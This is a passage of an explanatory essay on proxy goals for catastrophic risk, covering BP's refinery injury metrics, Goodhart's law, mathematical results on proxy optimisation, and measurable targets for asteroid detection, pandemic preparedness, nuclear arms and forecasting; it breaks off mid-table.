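BP's safety measurements had been improving before the explosion. Afterward, the company set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, to examine its five American refineries. The panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns accidents such as slips and falls, from process safety, which means keeping dangerous chemicals inside the equipment. BP had made real progress on personal safety but, according to the passage that Izundu quoted, it "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates as an indication of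 acceptable process safety performance".

ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries* says consultants working for the panel found that managers had ignored critical pipes whose walls were thinning, that equipment tests were overdue or badly done, and that all five refineries had failed to learn from near misses. An inspector could have found each of these process hazards without waiting for an explosion.

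The belief that small injuries predict large accidents goes back at least to Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company. In 1931 he estimated that for every serious injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many safety managers later took this to mean that reducing minor injuries would reduce deaths in the same proportion.

The evidence that reducing minor injuries prevents deaths is weak. Between 2008 and 2018, the rate of recorded injuries and illnesses in American private industry fell from 3.9 to 2.8 per 100 full-time workers, while the rate of deaths at work hardly moved, from 3.7 to 3.5 per 100,000. Some of the fall in injuries may reflect less reporting, which would make the injury rate an even poorer guide. Safety consultants who reviewed injuries at seven large companies found that only about a fifth came from situations that could easily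 have been fatal. Managers can learn almost nothing about the risk of death from a wrist sprained at a desk, but minor falls from ladders probably do help predict fatal ones, because the causes are the same.

These figures mostly concern workers who die one at a time, and explosions have even less in common with ordinary injuries than those deaths do. Texas City is only one case, and people study it because it exploded. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig is a second case. It blew up in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 people, while executives were on board to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. These two disasters show that a good injury record offers little reassurance about explosions, although they cannot show that it makes one more likely.

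The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigated Texas City, called on BP's executives to improve incident reporting and use new safety indicators. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard with four tiers of process-safety indicators. The first tier covers larger releases of dangerous material, and the second covers smaller ones. The third covers close calls, such as a rise in pressure beyond the safe limit. The fourth covers routine work, such as whether inspections are up to date, and would have included the overdue tests at BP's refineries.

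These indicators are more plausible proxies for an explosion than injury rates are, because a corroded pipe can cause both a small leak and a large one. But this argument rests on engineering, and a single company has far too few explosions to test it against its own history.

### Goodhart's law

BP's injury rate measured something real, but it covered too little of the risk. Even a proxy that covers a risk fairly well can become unreliable once people treat it as a target. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply his observation, known as Goodhart's law, to nearly any target.

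David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated at least four ways in which this can happen, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise:

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy reflects the goal only in part, so the highest scorers owe much of their score to something else | A basketball coach picks players by height alone |
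| Extremal | The link holds over the usual range and breaks beyond it | A plant adds alarms until operators start to ignore them |
| Causal | The proxy and the goal go together, but changing one does not change the other | A doctor suppresses a symptom and leaves the disease |
| Adversarial | People with other aims exploit the proxy | Workers hide injuries to protect a bonus |

People can correct for regressional failure by discounting the best scores, as a teacher might expect the top pupil in one test to do a little less well in the next. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of failure as the easiest to deal with. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because nobody has data from beyond the usual range. An experiment is the obvious check for causal failure. Managers can guard against gaming by using several measures or having outsiders do the counting.

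More measures help because each makes some ways of cheating harder. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that judges advertisements by how many clicks they get. Clicks may have predicted sales when all the advertisements were informative, but a misleading advertisement can attract clicks from people who don't want to buy anything. If the company also measures how long visitors stay on its website, a misleading advertisement is less likely to score well.

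The damage from Goodhart's law depends on the errors in the proxy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. It proves that the form depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. If very large gaps are common enough, a search for the highest score will mostly find options where the measure is badly wrong. One might expect large gaps when the goal is to prevent a rare catastrophe, because a single overlooked route to it can matter more than everything the proxy measures.

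### When maximising a proxy does harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in 2026), the philosopher Sven Neth examines when it does harm to keep increasing a proxy. Neth starts from a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which several things contribute to what people value, the proxy includes only some of them, and all of them compete for limited resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if people raise the proxy as high as possible, everything it leaves out falls to its lowest possible level, because people could otherwise take resources from whatever was still above its minimum and raise the proxy further.

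Neth gives an example with happiness and beauty, but the same numbers fit a refinery. Let x stand for protection against falls and y for protection against explosions, let overall safety be x + y, and suppose the budget allows any combination where:

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each further unit of either kind of protection then costs twice as much as the last. The best the refinery can do is about 3.32 units of each, for a total of 6.64. Suppose it starts with 3 of each, a total of 6, and its managers look only at x, the protection against falls. They have enough spare money to raise x to about 3.6 without reducing y, the protection against explosions, which brings the total to about 6.6. After that, they can raise x only by cutting y. They end with x at 4.25 and y at zero, so total protection is lower than when they started, even though x rose throughout.

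A refinery that started with only 2 of each would also end at 4.25, but for this one it would be a small improvement on 4. So a proxy can leave out something important and still do more good than harm. Neth proposes two conditions that separate the possibilities:

- **Minimal Balance** holds if every best achievable state has at least one of the omitted things above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then always falls short of the best.
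- **Actual Balance** holds if something that the proxy omits is above its minimum now, and if every achievable state with that thing at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then eventually does more harm than leaving things alone.

Both refineries meet the first condition, but only the one that starts at 3 and 3 meets the second. Proxies are therefore most dangerous for people who already have something to lose. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had proposed a different condition. Neth rejects it partly because it requires that things could get worse without limit, although a proxy can clearly do harm even when there is a limit.

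The result describes what eventually happens when a proxy is pursued without limit, but it does not predict how soon the harm begins. It also assumes that the proxy and the things it omits compete for the same resources. If a refinery can fix its ladders without taking inspectors away from the pipes, the argument is much weaker.

Neth considers several remedies. One is to keep updating the proxy to include whatever currently matters most, but people who could measure all of that would hardly need a proxy. A more modest remedy is to stop pursuing the proxy as soon as things get worse, but people can't tell when that happens if the risk is a rare catastrophe. A school that teaches to the test may hear complaints from universities within a few years, whereas a refinery could let its explosion protection deteriorate for decades before anyone found out.

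### How much a partial proxy can hide

A proxy goal can do harm even without extreme pressure to meet it. Suppose leaking pipes account for 60 percent of a plant's explosion risk and start-up mistakes for the other 40 percent. The company tracks leaks and halves that part of the risk. If nothing else changes, the total risk falls by 30 percent.

But suppose the company halved the risk from leaks by moving its most experienced staff from supervising start-ups to inspecting pipes, and the risk from start-ups doubled. The leaks now contribute 30 and the start-ups 80, so the total is 110. The plant is 10 percent more dangerous than before, but its managers have the same evidence of success as they would if the risk from start-ups had not changed, because they measure only the risk from leaks.

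More generally, if the proxy covers a share c of the risk, the effort cuts that part by a fraction r, and the uncovered part grows by a fraction g, the total falls only if:

c × r > (1 − c) × g

Coverage matters a great deal. For an effort that halves the tracked part, the table shows how large the benefit is if nothing else changes, and how far the untracked part can grow before it cancels the benefit:

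| Share of the risk the proxy covers | Fall in total risk if nothing else changes | Growth in the untracked part that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 21% |
| 60% | 30% | 75% |
| 90% | 45% | 450% |

If a proxy covers 90 percent of the risk, the untracked part would have to become five and a half times as large before the effort did any harm. But the coverage figure is itself a subjective estimate, and it will be too high if people have overlooked a route to the disaster.

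### Five tests for a proxy

These cases suggest some questions to ask before relying on a proxy:

1. Does changing the proxy change the risk? Someone should be able to describe each step between them and give evidence for it beyond the fact that the two have gone together in the past.
2. Does the proxy cover the main routes to the disaster, including any that the effort itself might open or widen?
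3. Does it respond to good work? A measure that stays the same whatever people do cannot guide them, and neither can one that moves mostly by luck.
4. Can people improve it without reducing the risk? If they can, and their pay or reputation depends on it, some of them probably will.
5. Could anything short of the disaster show that the proxy is wrong?

A proxy can do well on some of these questions and still be dangerous. Extra heartbeats responded quickly to treatment, and patients had no reason or means to fake them. They failed on the first two questions, but doctors did not know that until they had an answer to the fifth from a trial. BP's injury rate also responded to effort, and it failed mainly on coverage. Researchers who evaluate AI systems with benchmarks have to ask the same questions.

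The fifth question matters most when experts are confident about the others, because it can reveal that they were mistaken. It is hardest to satisfy for a disaster that would kill everyone, but people can still test parts of the path to one. A laboratory that relies on sealed doors to contain a virus can release harmless smoke behind them and look for leaks. It can also write down beforehand how much smoke would count as a failure, so that nobody can explain away a bad result. If smoke gets out, the laboratory learns that its proxy was unreliable. Even if none does, the staff still don't know how often people prop the doors open, or whether a technician might carry the virus out on a sleeve.

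## How have proxy goals fared against asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war?

Governments have set measurable targets against all three dangers, with very different results. Astronomers can count the asteroids they find, and observing an asteroid doesn't change its course. Health officials can score a country's preparations, but how the country fares in a pandemic depends on its whole society, including much that those officials don't control. Nuclear-armed governments react to each other's precautions, so a step that one takes to prevent a war may make another more afraid of being attacked.

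### Finding the large asteroids

In 1998 NASA set out to find, within ten years, 90 percent of the near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits pass close to the Earth's) more than a kilometre across. An impact by one that large could do damage worldwide. *NEOWISE Observations of Near-Earth Objects* (2011) used data from an infrared space telescope to estimate that there are 981 near-Earth asteroids of that size, give or take 19, and concluded that astronomers had met the goal.

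Congress had already set NASA a harder goal in 2005, which was to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. An asteroid of that size could devastate a region. NASA estimates that there are about 25,000 such objects and that completing the catalogue would remove 99 percent of the risk from unforeseen asteroid impacts. If that risk estimate is right, the goal does very well on coverage, one of the tests for a proxy.

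NASA missed the deadline by a wide margin. In February 2026, its planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, told a scientific meeting that astronomers had located only about 40 percent of the target asteroids (The Washington Times, 2026). NASA once put the rate of new finds at 500 a year for a search that relied mostly on ground-based telescopes. At that rate, astronomers would need another 25 years to reach 90 percent.

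Two new telescopes should speed up the search. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile began a ten-year survey in June 2026, and astronomers expect it to raise the share to 70 percent, according to The Planetary Society's *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory*. NASA is also building NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that aims to complete the search within 10 to 12 years of operation, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). But a shortage of funds had delayed the planned launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. On that schedule, NASA would reach the goal around 2038 to 2040, about two decades late.

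Even so, a public target is useful because missing it alerts funders to a failure they might otherwise not notice. Auditors can show Congress how far behind the asteroid search is, and Congress can decide whether to pay for a faster one.

The choice of what to count also matters. Todd (2026) reports in *Scientists have found 40,000 asteroids that could hit Earth* that astronomers catalogued their 40,000th near-Earth asteroid in September 2026. Only about a quarter of these are 140 metres or larger, so the total could keep rising quickly while the search for the more dangerous ones made little progress. The Russian news report *Астрономы каталогизировали 40-тысячный околоземный астероид* (2026) adds that astronomers have found only about 30 percent of the asteroids between 100 and 300 metres across.

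### Estimating a total that nobody has seen

Astronomers can't say they have found 40 percent of the asteroids without estimating how many there are, including those they have never seen. One method is to check how often a survey finds asteroids that are already in the catalogue. If a survey sees 100 large asteroids and 95 of them were already listed, the catalogue probably contains about 95 percent of all large asteroids. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many turn up in the next catch.

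The method assumes that all asteroids are equally easy to see, but they are not. Some have orbits that keep them out of view for years at a time. Suppose there are 1,000 asteroids, of which 900 are easy to find and 100 are hard:

1. Earlier surveys found 90 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones. The catalogue has 810 + 10 = 820 asteroids, so it is 82 percent complete.
2. A new survey sees half of the easy ones and 5 percent of the hard ones, or 450 + 5 = 455.
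3. About 405 of those 455 are already in the catalogue, which suggests that it is 89 percent complete.

The estimate is too high because both surveys tended to miss the same asteroids. The same problem arises in a reactor when failures share a cause.

Astronomers therefore also work out what each telescope could see. *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations* (2016) used the records of nine surveys, covering 10,033 nights, to calculate how well each one detected asteroids of a given brightness and speed. Researchers can then simulate a population of asteroids, work out which ones the telescopes would have detected, and compare the result with the real detections.

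An asteroid's size is also hard to measure, because an ordinary telescope detects reflected sunlight and a large dark asteroid can look like a small bright one. Astronomers used to treat every asteroid above a certain brightness as larger than 140 metres, but *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission* (2023) shows that many asteroids of that size are fainter. An infrared telescope avoids much of the problem by measuring heat.

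These difficulties greatly affect the result. The 2011 infrared study estimated that about 13,200 near-Earth asteroids were larger than 140 metres, roughly half the later figure of 25,000. A catalogue of 10,000 would be 76 percent complete by the older estimate and 40 percent by the newer one. Even descriptions of a single audit in 2014 differ. Physics Today's *NASA will not meet goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids* (2014) reported that NASA had found 10 percent of the objects over 140 metres, whereas the NASA Office of Inspector General later gave 24 percent for that year.

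Recent estimates agree much better. Grav, Mainzer and Masiero (2023) calculated 38 percent in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*. According to Inside Outer Space, the chairman of a House subcommittee said in May 2025 that NASA's estimate for the previous September was about 44 percent. The later figure of 40 percent is probably lower because of rounding and different estimates of the total. It doesn't mean that any asteroids were lost.

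### Less uncertainty or less danger?

Finding an asteroid does not change its orbit. An average near-Earth asteroid has about a 4 in a billion chance of hitting the Earth in any year, according to *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations*. Multiplying this by 981 kilometre-sized asteroids gives one impact about every 250,000 years, or a 1 in 2,500 chance per century.

Now suppose that astronomers find 90 percent of these asteroids and calculate that none of them will hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Only about 98 remain unknown, and the estimated chance of an impact this century falls to 1 in 25,000. The search has cut the estimate tenfold without changing the path of any asteroid. If it had found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth, the estimate would have risen almost to certainty.

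An asteroid search lowers the danger only if it finds an asteroid on course to hit Earth, because people would then have time to deflect it or evacuate the area. More likely, the search will find no such asteroid and show that the risk was smaller than people had feared. That is worth knowing, but a donor comparing an asteroid survey with a bed-net programme should not count a lower estimate of the risk as lives saved.

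The asteroid 2024 YR4 gave the public an example of how such estimates change. Astronomers discovered it at the end of 2024, and in January 2025 they calculated a small chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032. According to The Space Review, such odds usually fall to zero within days as astronomers refine the orbit. This time they rose, and NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February before falling to a few thousandths of a percent by the end of the month.

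The odds rose and then fell because astronomers' measurements improved, not because anything had happened to the asteroid. Suppose they know only that it will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a line a million kilometres long. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is roughly 1.3 percent. Better measurements then shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3.2 percent. Once the line is so short that the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost nothing.

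If astronomers correctly estimate a 3 percent chance of impact, further measurements should rule it out about 97 times in 100. The fall in the estimate therefore didn't prove that the alarm had been false, though some people thought it did. Astronomers could also explain each change in the estimate from the new measurements, which is rarely possible with estimates of the risk of war.

The asteroid 2024 YR4 was also too small to count toward either of NASA's goals, although it could have destroyed a city. It was estimated at the time to be 40 to 90 metres across.

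### Hitting an asteroid on purpose

On 26 September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one. DART hit it at more than 22,000 kilometres an hour. Dimorphos had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit, and the collision shortened this by 33 minutes, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026).

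NASA had said beforehand that a 73-second change in the target asteroid's orbital period would count as a success, so everyone would have recognised a failure. Astronomers chose a small asteroid orbiting a larger one partly because they could time its orbit from the ground. A similar push to an asteroid travelling alone around the Sun would have been much harder to measure.

The experiment and the search depend on each other because a gentle push needs time to work. If a spacecraft changes an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second, after a year the asteroid will be about 315 kilometres from where it would otherwise have been. After twenty years it will be about 6,300 kilometres away, roughly the Earth's radius. The actual distances also depend on the shape of the orbit. Finding asteroids early therefore makes deflection easier, and anyone can check this with arithmetic.

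DART was only one trial, and other asteroids may respond differently because debris flying off the surface adds to the push, by an amount that depends on what the asteroid is made of. The European Space Agency sent a second spacecraft, Hera, to find out more. In November 2026 it photographed the crater DART left on Dimorphos, which ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026) describes as the size of a stadium. Researchers want to determine the asteroid's mass to work out how much momentum the impact transferred. They still have no spacecraft ready to deflect a real threat.

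### Scoring countries before a pandemic

The Global Health Security Index appeared in October 2019, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. They used public information to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 in six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, treating patients, following international rules, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability and how well the government works.

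The Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first, with a score of 83.5, and Britain second. Both then had far more COVID-19 deaths than many countries with lower scores. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the index with reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020 and found a correlation of 0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1. A useful index should have a negative correlation with deaths, since better-prepared countries should have fewer of them. The World Health Organization's own assessment, the Joint External Evaluation, did no better, with a correlation of 0.37. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, also reported that the index failed to predict responses among the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

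One explanation is that these studies used misleading death counts, taken too early in the pandemic. The virus reached some well-connected rich countries early, and these countries also had older populations. Age is the most important risk factor for dying of COVID-19. A country that did few tests would also report few deaths from the disease, however many people it killed, and researchers have found that some countries undercounted deaths by a factor of 50 to 100. A country that scored low for detection could therefore appear to have handled the pandemic better than it did.

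In Europe, the result depended on when it was measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between index score and deaths per person was 0.52. It had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths per person, as the index's designers had expected.

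### Correcting for age and missing deaths

Researchers can avoid some of the undercounting by using excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above what they would expect in normal times. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, did this for 183 countries and also adjusted for age:

1. They took the American COVID-19 death rate for each age group.
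2. They applied those rates to each country's population, to find how many people would have died there if each age group had fared as it did in the United States.
3. They divided the country's excess deaths by that number. A result above 1 means that the country did worse than the United States, given its age structure.

Suppose the expected death rates are 1 per 1,000 people under 65 and 12 per 1,000 people over 65. In an old country of a million people, a fifth of them over 65, expected deaths would be 800 + 2,400 = 3,200. In a young country of the same size, with a twentieth over 65, they would be 950 + 600 = 1,550. If each country had 2,400 excess deaths, they would look equally successful before the adjustment. Dividing by expected deaths gives the old country a score of 0.75 and the young one 1.55.

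In the real data, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11 before the age adjustment, too weak to distinguish from zero, and −0.39 after it. Taking income into account, Ledesma and colleagues found that each additional 5 points on the index went with a ratio about 0.21 lower. The 2021 edition of the index could have reflected what happened in the pandemic's first year, but the 2019 edition gave almost the same result.

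The adjustment is reasonable, but the result depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. Many countries do not register all their deaths, so researchers fill the gaps with models. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When they repeated the analysis with estimates from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*, the link disappeared. They suggest that those models rely more heavily on reported COVID-19 deaths, which might bring back the old problem. That is plausible, but someone who trusted the other estimates could equally conclude that the index had no effect. Several of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the index's publishers, as the GHS Index website acknowledges in part.

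*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* compared countries' preparedness scores with their COVID-19 death rates 300 days after the first reported case. A 10 percent higher score was associated with a 3 percent higher reported death rate. After a correction for missing deaths, the rate was 7 percent lower, and after a further correction for age, it was 10 percent lower. Only the last figure was near the usual threshold for statistical significance.

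Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, adjusted the figures for age in a selection of countries and found that their ranking barely changed. Countries in such comparisons tend to have good death records and fairly similar age structures, which may explain why the adjustment mattered less than it did across 183 countries.

### Preparedness or wealth?

Even a reliable correlation would not show that a country can save lives by raising its score. Rich countries with competent governments tend to score well and also have other advantages in a pandemic. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, using 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately,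 the link weakened, and in most years they could not distinguish it from chance in either group.

Advanced economies averaged 57.9 on the index and emerging ones 47.4, so much of the overall pattern came from the difference between the groups. Jang and colleagues concluded that the index is better at indicating a country's general capacity than at predicting how countries of similar wealth will fare. Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a modest effect harder to detect, so their result doesn't prove that preparation is useless.

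The parts of the index tell a similar story. These are some of the correlations that Ledesma and colleagues found with age-adjusted excess deaths, before taking income into account:

| Part of the index | Correlation with excess deaths |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Risk environment as a whole | −0.59 |
| Rapid response as a whole | −0.34 |
| Early detection as a whole | −0.25 |
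| Practising response plans | −0.12 |
| Running an emergency response | −0.03 |

The parts of the score that are easiest to improve had some of the weakest links to the outcome. A health ministry could hold more drills within a year, but it can't make the whole government effective. The United States, for example, had the highest overall score, but among 57 high-income countries it ranked 30th for risk environment, and 40 of the others had a lower ratio of excess deaths.

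Geography matters too, and the index gave it little weight. Islands such as New Zealand could keep the virus out by closing their borders. The correlation between score and age-adjusted excess deaths was −0.53 among 145 countries and territories that are not islands, but there was no clear link among 49 islands. Many small Pacific islands had low scores and few deaths.

The evidence suggests that the index measured something real about countries, but not that a government should expect fewer deaths for every point it gains. COVID-19 was also only one test, and different preparations might work better against a virus that mostly killed children or one that spread in hospitals.

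The GHS Index team used the pandemic to check whether the 2019 edition had contained the right information. They found that political and governance factors mattered. Other researchers have moved toward measuring performance in real outbreaks. The "7-1-7" target, proposed in 2021, gives a country 7 days to detect an outbreak, 1 day to notify the authorities and 7 days to complete the first steps of a response. When researchers applied it to 41 outbreaks and similar events in five countries, about a quarter met all three limits.

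Health officials use measles and cholera outbreaks in a way similar to how reactor engineers use near misses. These outbreaks happen every year, so officials can see which step was slow and try to fix it. They still have to assume that a country that quickly contains cholera would do better against a new virus that spreads before people feel ill.

### Counting warheads

The world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s and about 13,000 in 2021, a fall of more than 80 percent. The number of warheads is easier to measure than most proxies, at least where governments agree to inspections. But the fall may overstate the progress, because a few hundred warheads could still kill tens of millions of people, and perhaps many more through famine if smoke from burning cities cooled the climate. The number is also a poor guide to whether anyone will use them.

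Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 warheads, and that two warheads aimed at a missile silo have a 96 percent chance of destroying it. The danger depends heavily on how they arrange them:

| | 1,000 missiles with 1 warhead each | 100 missiles with 10 warheads each |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads the attacker fires | 1,000 | 200 |
| Enemy silos attacked | 500 | 100 |
| Enemy warheads left | 520 | 40 |
| Attacker's warheads left | 0 | 800 |

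Even when two countries have the same number of warheads, their incentive to strike first depends on how many warheads each missile carries. If each missile carries one, the side that strikes first ends up disarmed. Putting ten on each gives the first to strike an enormous advantage, so in a crisis each side has a reason to fire before the other does.

Arms treaties can backfire if they limit the wrong thing. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of missile launchers. The agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries kept fitting several to each missile, so their totals kept rising. They had begun developing such missiles before the treaty, so it was not the only cause of the increase. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, did limit warheads, but it counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many.

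Defenders of treaties can reply that warhead counts measure only part of the benefit. Inspections and data exchanges also help each side know what the other has, which makes a mistaken fear of attack less likely.

### One measure, two theories

People who want to prevent nuclear war disagree about what would cause one. Some think the main danger is that a government will fire first because it fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack. Others worry more that an aggressor will start a war because it doubts that its rival would fight back. The same policy can look helpful under one theory and harmful under the other:

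| Policy | If fear of a surprise attack is the main danger | If doubt about the rival's resolve is the main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Making missiles more accurate | Harmful, because they can destroy the rival's missiles in their silos | Helpful, because a threat to hit military targets is easier to believe |
| Building missile defences | Harmful, because the rival may fear an attack followed by a weak reply | Helpful, because a protected country can make more credible threats |
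| Promising never to use nuclear weapons first | Helpful, if the rival believes the promise | Harmful, because it may invite an attack with ordinary weapons |
| Taking missiles off high alert | Helpful, because leaders have more time to check a warning | Harmful, if an aggressor thinks it can act before they are ready |

Each theory has more detailed versions that could change some of these answers. Supporters of high alert, for instance, also argue that two governments racing to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis could frighten each other into war. Astronomers disagree about how much a better asteroid catalogue helps, whereas informed people disagree about whether a nuclear policy reduces the risk or increases it.

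Two researchers at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reviewed possible "intermediate goals" for reducing nuclear risk, meaning goals more specific than "reduce nuclear risk" but less specific than a particular campaign. They listed "increasing or decreasing the accuracy of nuclear weapons" as a single goal, which they expected to reduce risk moderately. They also warned that limiting the harm a nuclear war would do could weaken deterrence and so make war more likely.

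The review covers about thirty goals for making nuclear war or other detonations less likely. These are some of its ratings:

| Goal | Expected effect on the risk | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Complete nuclear disarmament | Major reduction | Almost impossible unless the world changes radically |
| Fewer warheads on each missile | Major reduction | Moderately hard |
| Fewer nuclear accidents | Major reduction | Moderately hard |
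| Taking weapons off high alert | Moderate reduction | Moderately hard |
| Hotlines between all nuclear powers | Moderate reduction | Moderately hard |
| Pledges not to use nuclear weapons first | Small reduction | Moderately hard |

The two researchers call these ratings very tentative. They wrote most of the review before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, ran out of time and published it unfinished in 2023. They also thought reducing the chance of nuclear war was probably a less promising use of extra effort than limiting its damage or helping people survive it. The review is more useful as a list of options than as evidence that any of them works.

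### What close calls show

False alarms are another possible proxy, and may be better than warheads because a mistaken warning could start a war directly. Several have been serious. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the American warning system, and screens showed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radar stations and found no sign of one. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket, and the warning reached President Yeltsin, although Norway had told Russia about the launch beforehand.

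These events are hard to score the way reactor engineers score near misses, because engineers have counts of pump failures and nobody has counted how often a frightened president or general decides to launch. Some historians think Petrov's decision may have prevented a war, while others point out that his superiors would have looked for radar confirmation before acting.

The absence of a nuclear war can't settle the disagreement, just as safe landings couldn't settle how risky the shuttle was. If ten close calls had each had a 10 percent chance of causing a nuclear war, the chance of getting through all ten would be about 35 percent. At 0.1 percent each, it would be about 99 percent, so a hundredfold difference in the risk per close call changes the chance of avoiding war less than threefold.

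The number of false alarms is also a poor target. Armed forces could reduce it by hiding incidents, as some of the units that Sagan studied had reason to do, and a rise in reported alarms might only mean that officers had become more honest. Armed forces could also make their sensors less sensitive, but then they would be more likely to miss a real attack, and a government that feared this might keep its missiles on higher alert.

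Close calls are still useful for finding particular faults. After the 1979 alarm, the Americans set up a facility for running tests away from the live warning system. Whichever theory of deterrence is right, this removed one way for a war to start by mistake, even if nobody could say how much the total risk had fallen.

### How much would a policy help?

In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024, the median nuclear expert estimated about a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. Skilled general forecasters estimated about 1 percent. Both groups thought that a package of six policies, including better crisis communication between governments, would cut the risk by about half.

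The two groups' estimates of the danger differed fivefold, but they agreed on how much the policies would reduce it. Both groups may have understood how confusion in a crisis leads to war. They may also have chosen "about half" because it seemed a natural answer for a package of sensible policies.

Rethink Priorities puts the yearly chance of nuclear conflict at around 1 percent, and probably between 0.3 and 3 percent. Over the 28 years to 2050, a yearly risk of 1 percent gives about a 25 percent chance of at least one conflict, while the low and high estimates give 8 and 57 percent. A policy that halved a yearly risk of 1 percent would bring it to 0.5 percent, which is still inside the original range.

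## Can forecasts stand in for results?

People who can't observe a risk could ask good forecasters to estimate it. Suppose a panel with an excellent record puts the chance of a devastating pandemic this century at 2 percent. Governments then agree to inspect each other's laboratories, and the panel lowers its estimate to 1.5 percent. Under this proposal, funders would count that half-point drop as progress and support whatever work produces the largest drops. The forecast would then be a proxy goal that people could set for almost any danger.

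The size of the drop depends partly on what the panel already expected. Suppose the forecasters think the risk is 1 percent with inspections and 2 percent without, and are 80 percent sure that governments will agree to inspections. Their estimate is (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 2), or 1.2 percent, before the agreement and 1 percent afterwards. It drops by only 0.2 percentage points, although they believe that inspections cut the risk by a full point. As with asteroids, the estimate could also fall simply because researchers had learned more, such as that a feared virus was harmless.

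Funders can avoid both problems by asking the panel directly what the inspections would achieve, but they would still need a reason to trust its answer.

### Scoring a very small probability

Forecasters earn trust by answering many questions whose outcomes soon become known. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues tested forecasters this way in tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, and called the best performers superforecasters. According to *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), the organisers chose events that experts thought had between a 10 and a 90 percent chance of happening. Rarer events would have revealed little about who was good at forecasting.

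Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of unrelated disasters a 1 percent chance, another gives each a 0.1 percent chance, and none of them happens. The likelihood ratio shows how many such questions it would take to favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1:

1. The second forecaster gave each quiet result a probability of 0.999, and the first gave it 0.99.
2. Each quiet result therefore favours the second by 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.009 to 1.
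3. The number of questions needed is ln 20 / ln (0.999 / 0.99) = 2.996 / 0.00905, or about 330.

Distinguishing a probability of 0.1 percent from one of 0.01 percent would take about ten times as many questions. The questions also have to be independent, so 330 questions about pandemics that might start in the same few laboratories would be equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

The choice of scoring rule matters too. The Brier score, which most tournaments use, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. These are the penalties for a single question:

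| | Forecast of 1% | Forecast of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty, no disaster | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
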